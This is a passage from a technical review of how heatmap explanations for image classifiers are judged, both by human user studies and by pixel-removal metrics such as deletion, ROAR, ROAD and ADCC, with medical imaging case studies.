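The colour scale and threshold can change how the same map looks to a reader. Suppose the average score is 0.9 on the dog's head, 0.6 on its body, 0.5 on a book beside it and 0.4 on the wall. A colour scale from 0 to 1 tints the whole picture, while a threshold of 0.55 leaves colour only on the dog. Some software also stretches every map to fill the colour scale, so scores between 0.50 and 0.52 look as varied as scores between 0 and 1. None of these display choices changes the classifier or the ranking of the regions.

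There is little evidence on how much the display affects people's decisions. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, and only two varied the display. In one, radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, and the less experienced did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with red for a fracture and blue for none. The other study found no difference between colouring the important regions and blurring the rest. *See What I Mean?* (2025) tests the effect more directly by varying the colour palette of LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME maps and measuring both how confident people feel and how well they judge whether a prediction is correct.

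*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue. This advice may have some basis, because the researchers had seen the classifier focus on features inside the tumour when it was right and miss important ones when it was wrong. But the amount of blue depends partly on how the software scales the scores, and a classifier that misread the tissue inside the tumour could still produce a heatmap that passes both checks.

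### How often papers rely on examples

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, the review of 312 papers mentioned earlier, gives the most detailed count. Of these papers, 33% offered only examples as evidence and 22% included a user study. Under a quarter of the papers with user studies, about 16, involved experts in the field of application. The share of papers with only examples fell between 2016 and 2020, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

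A newer and much larger count found a far lower rate of user studies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, had done such testing.

This figure is probably much too low. Müller found that abstracts of heatmap papers often don't mention a user study, so a search of titles and abstracts would miss many of these studies. Suh and colleagues also counted any paper with the right keywords, while the earlier review counted only papers from leading conferences that introduced a method. Suh and colleagues accept that their criteria are imprecise, but calculate that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

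Studies with human participants can also be poor tests. Suh and colleagues report that many of the 128 papers simply asked people whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen didn't state how many people took part.

Better-designed preference tests have a related problem. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw heatmaps from four methods side by side and chose the "clearest and most accurate explanation". The researchers balanced the methods and randomized the order of presentation, which removes some sources of bias. However, they told participants to favour maps that highlighted the relevant pixels, and participants could only guess which pixels were relevant to the classifier, so their choices measure plausibility.

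### Evidence of confirmation bias

To demonstrate confirmation bias, researchers have to establish what people believed beforehand and then show that those people favour evidence that agrees with their beliefs over equally good evidence that conflicts with them. Rosbach and colleagues come closest to doing this. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Among the wrong final estimates, they compared cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate with cases where it was further away.

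| AI's number | Weight of expert's first estimate | Weight of AI's number | Expert's confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to first estimate | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Further away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The experts gave more weight to advice that matched their own mistake and felt more confident after receiving it. Part of the difference may come from the analysis, because only the close cases had to have a first estimate, AI number and final estimate that all erred in the same direction. Trained people also have some reason to discount advice that is far from their own estimate. The main limitation is that the experts saw numbers, not heatmaps.

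There is less evidence about explanations themselves. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of decisions to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision but didn't change it when the explanations contradicted it. Müller reports that in a study by Balayn and colleagues (2022), some professional AI developers working with heatmaps found an apparent fault in a few examples and then stopped looking for others. One would expect this from confirmation bias, but the finding comes from interviews and has no comparison group.

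### Trust in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of a prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants would have to use the explanation. They tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions and displays it directly as a heatmap.

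| Heatmap | Photographs | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants' approval was therefore weak evidence that a prediction was right. If half of the predictions were right, a participant's approval of a prediction shown with a Grad-CAM map would raise the probability that it was right from 0.50 to only 0.52 for birds and 0.56 for ImageNet.

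Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, but the experiment can't establish that. Participants didn't know which class the network had predicted, so they had no opinion about it to confirm. They may have assumed that classifiers are usually right, or found it easier to agree. Kim and colleagues didn't include a group that saw no explanations because, with the class names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. But that group would still have shown how often people answer "correct" by default.

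Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map fitted the object, which also counts against the idea that object-shaped maps had persuaded them. The BagNet figures show that an accurate map doesn't prevent misplaced trust. Even if a map shows exactly which feathers counted as evidence for a species, someone who doesn't know birds can't tell whether those feathers are good evidence.

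In a harder task, participants saw four predictions with their heatmaps and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, so the maps were almost useless when a warning was most needed.

Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet version with the true class name displayed, and accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that the name may have made people prefer maps that covered the named object, which would be confirmation bias as defined above. A direct test would be to show two groups the same map with different labels and compare their ratings.

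### When people ignore the map

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers had deliberate faults. The table gives median ratings for three of the conditions.

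| Classifier | Gradient map | SmoothGrad map | Integrated gradients map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels mainly because it named the wrong breeds. They did the same when the classifier's last layer had random weights or when the photographs showed breeds it had never learned. They were less sure about the classifier that relied on the background. Most said its maps didn't highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound classifier's.

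These results don't demonstrate confirmation bias, since most participants noticed that the background classifier's maps conflicted with their expectations. Relying on the labels was also sensible, because the maps could hardly have exposed the fault. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues found that a training picture's map looked much the same whether the network had learned the right or the wrong label for it. They add that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know nothing about.

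Nguyen and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Müller reviews, tested whether heatmaps help people check a classifier's label. For everyday objects from ImageNet, the maps didn't make people more accurate. They were no more useful than maps of the photograph's most eye-catching parts, which are made without using the classifier. AI experts gained no more from them than other participants. For categories that are hard to tell apart, the maps had no overall effect, but they made people less accurate on adversarially altered pictures. Müller suggests that participants who couldn't identify the object accepted the classifier's label.

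If a heatmap leads readers to give up their own opinion and follow the model, this is closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, than to confirmation bias, which makes people keep their opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came without heatmaps, so a study of heatmaps has to separate the effect of the map from that of the prediction shown with it.

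### Tasks in which maps help

Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, 26 found benefits, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects under different conditions. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of all the studies in the review reported a statistical analysis.

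The task explains much of the variation in how well heatmaps help people. They helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in a classifier, especially when it relied on the wrong part of the picture. They rarely helped people classify the pictures themselves, probably because a heatmap shows where the classifier's evidence is, and many tasks require knowing what the evidence means. For instance, heatmaps made no difference when researchers asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces. The participants presumably knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to turn them into an age.

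In experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), whether heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's answers depended on the task. Participants studied the classifier's predictions with heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new pictures without them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad maps all helped with a husky and wolf classifier whose dataset was biased. None of the methods helped people predict a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. Müller gives the example of two similar fox species, and suggests that the maps for right and wrong predictions looked almost identical.

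Colin and colleagues also included maps of eye-catching regions that ignored the classifier. People who studied these maps predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who had no maps, while some of the real heatmaps improved predictions. This is good evidence that those heatmaps gave people usable information about the classifier. The husky task was easy, though, as *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out about the original study by Ribeiro and colleagues. That study had only two classes and an obvious bias, and the 2020 paper questions whether its results would carry over to more complex classifiers.

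Heatmaps can also teach people to classify difficult pictures. In two studies in Müller's review, learners saw heatmaps as feedback while they practised telling similar categories apart, and they did better in a later test. To help learners, a map only has to highlight a feature that distinguishes the categories. It could do that even if the classifier also used other features, so better learning is not evidence that the map is faithful.

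*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) found that explanations helped people detect errors in a different task, in which a system answers questions about documents and marks the evidence on the page. Participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and often worked out the answer from the explanation alone. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, though they may not do so in practice. An answer in a document is easier to verify than a bird species, because a reader can read the marked text.

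### Doctors reading heatmaps

Medical studies have had mixed results. In a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), doctors graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. According to Müller, heatmaps made the doctors more accurate when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes. The display may contribute to such errors, because software that stretches every map to the full colour scale will highlight something even in a healthy eye.

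*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. Because they all saw the images without maps first, some of the gain may come from looking at the same images twice. Some may also come from learning the AI's prediction, and simply stating that prediction might have helped as much. A fairer test would randomize the order and include a group that sees the prediction without a map.

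### A blinded comparison

Suppose an engineer wants to compare Grad-CAM with a mask method on a dog-breed classifier. The following protocol addresses the above biases one at a time.

1. Before making any maps, the engineer fixes the number of photographs, the colour scale and any threshold. This prevents them from adjusting the display until a favourite method looks best.
2. A computer draws the photographs at random, half from the classifier's correct predictions and half from its errors. This prevents the selection of flattering examples.
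3. Each viewer writes down which part of the photograph they think the classifier used, before seeing a map. This makes confirmation bias measurable, because the engineer can later compare maps that match the viewer's expectation with maps that don't. The doctors in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* followed a similar procedure, recording a diagnosis for each X-ray before they saw the AI's heatmap.
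4. The engineer hides the names of the methods and shuffles the maps. This guards against loyalty to one's own method and against the reputation of a famous one.
5. The engineer mixes in edge drawings, central blobs and maps from a scrambled copy of the network. These reveal how readily viewers accept any map that looks sensible.
6. Viewers predict whether the label will change when the engineer covers a particular region, and a second group makes the same predictions without a map. This counters the preference for attractive maps, because the classifier's response decides who is right.
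7. The engineer reports every judgement, including those on maps that nobody found convincing. This prevents selective reporting.

If viewers accept 70% of the real maps and 60% of the controls, their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, as in the invented example near the beginning. With 100 judgements of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 500 of each, the standard error falls to about 3 points. In practice, the engineer would need more than 500 of each, because judgements by the same viewer are not independent.

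The edge drawings and blobs contain no information about the classifier, so they can also be used to study confirmation bias more closely. Suppose viewers accept 75% of these maps when the marked region matches what they wrote down, and 35% when it doesn't. The 40-point gap then comes from the viewers' expectations. Some of it may be reasonable, because a person who is usually right about a classifier should trust a map more when it agrees with them. Viewers' predictions without a map in step 6 show how often they are right. If they do little better than chance, their expectations are not a good reason to trust one map over another.

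Step 6 can still miss a difference between two maps if viewers can't use it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests how much a heatmap's accuracy matters to viewers by varying it directly, using line graphs and a simulated AI whose evidence is known exactly. Participants learn to predict the AI's answers from heatmaps that overlap the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each person sees only one of these levels.

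## Testing a map by removing pixels

Removal tests evaluate a map without relying on a viewer's judgment. They delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and record how far the classifier's output falls, because removing the evidence for a label should lower its probability. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the random-mask method described earlier, proposed deletion and insertion, the two scores that many later studies use.

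### Deletion and insertion

In an invented example, a classifier is given a photograph of a greyhound with four regions of equal size: the dog's head, its body, a book and a wall. The classifier's probability for "greyhound" starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.5 when the head is visible, 0.2 for the body and 0.1 for the book. The wall adds nothing, so the whole photograph gets 0.9. A correct map ranks the regions in that order, and a bad one reverses it. The deletion test removes the regions in the map's order, and the insertion test adds them to an empty picture in the same order.

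| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct map | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, reversed map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, correct map | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, reversed map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Each test's score is the area under its curve. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Random pixel orders average 0.50 on both tests here, which is the baseline for an uninformative map.

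The two scores always add up to 1 in this example because each region has a separate effect. In real networks, regions can interact. If either the head or the body were enough for a probability of 0.9, removing only the head would leave the probability at 0.9, and adding only the head to an empty picture would raise it to 0.9. A map that ranks the head first would then look poor at the start of the removal test and excellent at the start of the restoration test.

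*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives another reason for disagreement. Deletion starts from the real photograph, so its early steps use images similar to those the network was trained on, while insertion often starts from a black image. The paper prefers deletion for this reason. It also found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, so the choice of score partly determines which method ranks highest.

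### What a removed pixel becomes

Like a mask method, a removal test must replace each removed pixel with a fill value. The class probability may then fall because the removed pixels contained evidence the network used, or because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points from the remaining pixels. Without retraining, researchers would have attributed those 63 points to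 lost evidence.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

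They applied it to 18 versions of the common gradient methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting. They used a random ranking and an edge detector as controls. Raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues had favoured for its visual coherence, did worse than a single unsmoothed map.

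Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy maps, and the other takes the variance of the maps. If a pixel's gradient is 5 in half of the noisy copies and −5 in the other half, the network is equally sensitive to that pixel in every copy. SmoothGrad still gives it a score of 0, while both variants give it 25.

ROAR is open to the objection that it tests new networks rather than the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels were useless or redundant, and removing more pixels should eventually show which.

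The paper that introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) supported retraining with an experiment on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs contained information about the label. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 uninformative inputs first. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. But the uninformative inputs contained the same random noise as the informative ones, so the original model could use them to cancel the noise. The early fall may therefore have correctly shown that this model depended on them. ROAR measures where a dataset holds usable information about the label, which may differ from what a particular classifier uses.

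The test also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, because retraining takes so much computation. Grad-CAM and the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored slightly better there than the paper's own, more detailed maps, but smoothing the paper's maps made the results similar. Smoothing adds no information about the classifier, so the gain must come from the test. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can work out scattered missing pixels from those around them, while a connected hole removes the neighbours as well.

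### Labels that leak through the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another fault in ROAR. In its example, a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR blacks it out. A retrained network can still read the answer from the position of the black patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a very poor score.

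They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered picture, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third term can cancel the second.

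In the left-or-right task, the two answers are equally common, so the mask reveals 1 bit, which is the whole answer. If the remaining pixels reveal nothing, the total should be zero. With a black fill, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and the total is $0+1-0=1$ bit, which is wrong. With a fill that hides the mask perfectly, the third term is 1 and the total is correct, $0+1-1=0$.

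The same problem should concern anyone who uses these tests on photographs. If flat grey covers exactly the pixels of a greyhound, the grey area still shows the dog's outline.

Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recover. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), removes either the most important or the least important pixels first. In earlier tests, these two orders often produced very different rankings of the same methods. With the new fill, the rankings agreed much better. Retraining also made so little difference that they dropped it, which cut computation by up to 99%.

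ROAD is therefore practical, and it scores the original network. But Rong and colleagues accept that no fill can make the picture and the mask fully independent if both depend on the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAD shares ROAR's persistent bias towards blurry maps.

### Whether the scores agree with each other

A removal score that measures faithfulness well should still rank the same method first after small changes in procedure. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one network with 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels one at a time.

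Gradient × input ranked first when the most important pixels were removed first and filled with the average colour. When the fill was random colours, SHAP, a method that divides credit among inputs using ideas from game theory, ranked first. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the order of the methods and put the edge detector among the best.

Tomsett and colleagues attribute the edge detector's success to the low scores it gives large areas of flat colour. Replacing those areas with another flat colour destroys little information. Recolouring the pixels along an edge changes the contrast but does not remove the edge. An outline map can therefore do well when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first and badly when the highest-ranked are removed first, whatever the classifier uses.

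They also checked whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one picture to the next. For this they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pictures and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every picture and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37.

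Part of this disagreement may reflect real differences between pictures, since one method could suit a picture of a frog and another a picture of a ship. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied with the class. Even so, a method's average score over 10,000 pictures is little help in deciding whether to trust its map of the next one. They tested only one network on one task, and they present the results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

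### A meaningless map with a nearly perfect score

The scores "average drop" and "average increase" have a simpler weakness, which is that they don't penalize a map for keeping too much of the photograph. Average drop multiplies the photograph by the map, which darkens low-scoring pixels, and measures the percentage by which the class probability falls. Average increase is the share of photographs for which the probability rises.

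In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploited this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top left cell, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map leaves the photograph almost unchanged. They scored Fake-CAM on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, alongside Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a variant that sets its weights by running the network on masked photographs. The table gives the results for VGG-16, in percent.

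| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM beat every real method on the first two scores. It did poorly on deletion, but its insertion score was still well above Grad-CAM's. Nearly all the pixels in its map have the same value, so the order in which the insertion test restores them depends on how the software sorts equal numbers. Its insertion score therefore doesn't measure anything about the network.

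Poppi and colleagues proposed a score called ADCC, the harmonic mean of three numbers: 1 minus the average drop, 1 minus the average brightness of the map, and the correlation between the map and a new map of the masked photograph. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so Fake-CAM, whose map is bright across the whole picture, scored almost zero.

This repair lasted until somebody tried a different fake. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, set every pixel to 0.5 except for one at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map merely dims the photograph. If dimming cost the network 10% of its confidence, and the map stayed the same when computed again, the combined score would be

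$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{1}}\approx0.73,$$

and Poppi and colleagues had reported 0.75 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the half-bright map did in fact score about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC.

ROAD gave low scores to this map and to two other fakes, because when a map's ranking isn't useful, removing its top pixels first has no more effect than removing its bottom pixels first. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replace average drop with ROAD in the combined score. They also found that average drop agreed least with the truth on networks whose evidence they knew. ROAD's dependence on pixel order is also a limitation, because a map that gives the dog 0.90 and the wall 0.89 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.90 and 0.10, although the two look very different to a reader.

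Average drop is still commonly used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, lists it as one of the field's standard measures, along with deletion, insertion, ROAD and ADCC.

### Hands and leaves

Two applied papers from 2026 used almost the same procedure and got opposite deletion results. Both tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 pictures, replaced removed pixels with pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, and used a random pixel order as the control.

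| Study | Score | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Sign language | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Plant disease | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Plant disease | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs. The maps peaked on the fingers, even in front of brightly coloured lockers or a whiteboard covered in writing, and they clearly beat the random order on both the insertion and deletion tests. The Grad-CAM++ maps, which fit the fingers tightly, scored worse than the broader Grad-CAM maps. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses the whole hand. The insertion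 result alone would not support this, because insertion tends to give spread-out maps better scores. But deletion tends to give sharp maps better scores, and it also ranked Grad-CAM above Grad-CAM++.

This is decent evidence that the maps located something the network depends on. However, a random order is easy to beat, since a plain central blob matched a real method on insertion in experiments by Gupta and colleagues. Comparing the maps with a blob or a rough outline of the hand would have shown how much they add beyond the hand's location.

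In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a similar network to recognize diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The maps again looked sensible, peaking on diseased leaf tissue, but removing the top-ranked pixels did less harm than removing pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, in which the leaf fills most of the frame. If signs of disease cover the leaf, cutting out one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. They judge insertion and average drop more informative for such pictures and conclude that the maps show what the network uses.

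Their explanation is reasonable. Random removal damages every part of the leaf a little, while compact removal leaves most parts intact, so spread-out evidence would produce this result. But they chose which scores to believe after seeing them. The margin on insertion is small, and Fake-CAM beat the average drop score. If the evidence is everywhere, a map with a compact peak will lead readers to overestimate how special the peak is.

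The random order could instead have won the deletion test because this network handles blur better than noise. Mandal and colleagues found that its accuracy stayed above 90% at the fourth of five blur strengths, while noise reduced it to 67% at the third strength and 20% at the fifth. Removing a connected region replaces it with a blurred patch, which the network can handle. Removing random pixels produces a fine-grained mixture of sharp and blurred values, which may affect the network more like noise.

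Further tests on the same network could tell these explanations apart from an unfaithful map.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The evidence covers the whole leaf | Most small patches of leaf, shown alone, are enough for the right label |
| The network reacts to the grain | Adding the same grain only to the plain background lowers the class probability |
| The map marks the wrong places | Removing a region of the same shape elsewhere on the leaf does more harm than removing the marked one |

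More than one of the explanations in the table could be true. The third test is the most useful because it compares two connected holes, which cancels most of the effect of the fill. Removing the lowest-ranked parts of the leaf first, as ROAD does, would approximate this test with less work. In both studies, the maps also passed a randomization test, fading to a nearly uniform field when the researchers scrambled the later layers, but passing does not show which explanations are true.

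### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* varied the fill deliberately. Its classifier sorts MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier is a transformer, which cuts each image into patches and uses "attention" weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. The researchers trained it on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116. The classifier's accuracy was only 57%, though it was better at separating malignant scans from the rest than at separating out either of the other two classes.

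The study compared Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and several methods based on attention weights. One of these, gradient attention rollout, combines attention weights with gradients across all the layers. The study removed patches in steps of 5%, using four different methods of removal. Three replaced the patches with an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the network's calculations. The table gives deletion scores, averaged over the three classes.

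| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random order by 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The same HiResCAM maps beat the random order by 0.095 with attention masking. The scores with black patches are all close to one third, the average expected from a network that can no longer distinguish between three classes. The first few black patches probably disrupted the network's predictions so much that their position hardly mattered.

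The researchers prefer attention masking because it adds no strange values. The random row supports this choice, since removing random patches by masking did the least damage. Masking works only for transformers, so it can't be used on a network like VGG-16.

They also stress that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. For the two leading methods, the evidence for this is limited because their confidence intervals overlap under every fill. Another method, GMAR, has a deletion score of 0.412 in one of the paper's tables and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same setting, so small differences deserve little weight. The finding that all differences nearly disappear under a black fill is more secure.

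The second pitfall is that some maps are specific to a class and others are not. A map of plain attention weights is the same for every class, while a Grad-CAM map for "malignant" uses the gradient of that class. Since the test tracks the probability of one class, it favors class-specific maps. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512, while plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. The averaging also replaced positive gradients with absolute values, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change. Still, the result shows that a ranking of methods can conflate which parts of an image the network attends to with which parts count towards a label.

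A map's appearance predicted its scores poorly. In the paper's malignant example, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. Yet Grad-CAM had the best overall deletion and insertion scores among the class-specific methods.

### Controls for a mammogram audit

A removal test alone cannot explain why a map misses a lesion, so *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* combines it with other controls. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, and can hide them. The audit tests whether heatmaps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts and, if so, whether the cause is the images, the maps or the classifiers.

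It covers 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion and three kinds of convolutional network, each trained five times so that no network explained a patient it had trained on. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the lesion in 44% of the dense views and 58% of the others. A second score compares how strongly the map marks the lesion and the rest of the breast. Apart from a small correction that keeps it finite, it is

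$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{\text{average map value inside the lesion}}{\text{average map value in the rest of the breast}}.$$

A uniform map scores 0 bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Scores were lower in dense breasts than in other breasts by 0.86 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.62 for integrated gradients and 1.27 for occlusion. For Grad-CAM, this means the ratio was about 45% lower in dense breasts.

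The model-free control is a filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier. Its gap was −0.44 bits, so lesions in dense tissue stand out less in the image itself. All three attribution methods had larger gaps than the control, but after correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant only for occlusion. The images may therefore account for much of the Grad-CAM and integrated-gradients gaps.

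When the audit scrambled the networks' weights, their maps showed no gap between dense and other breasts. The gap for trained networks was larger by 0.84 bits with Grad-CAM and by 0.67 bits with integrated gradients. Both differences were significant, though the integrated gradients figure comes only from ResNet-50, the one network whose weights the audit scrambled for that method. Whatever makes these maps worse in dense breasts therefore depends on what the networks have learned.

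The audit's pixel-removal test used ROAD's fill on 1% to 20% of the breast. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the top-ranked pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. This test is easy to pass, since a map's ranking only has to be better than its reverse. The audit doesn't report this figure for the bright-spot filter, which might also have passed often.

The lesion-filling test described earlier showed that the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, by 0.34 units of the raw malignancy score. Some maps that missed the lesion may therefore have accurately shown what the classifiers relied on.

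The mix of cancers also differed between the two groups. Clusters of tiny calcium specks made up 58.7% of lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and maps of such clusters scored 1.81 bits lower than maps of solid lumps. The audit adjusted for this and other differences, such as lesion size.

| Measure | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits |
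| Integrated gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits |
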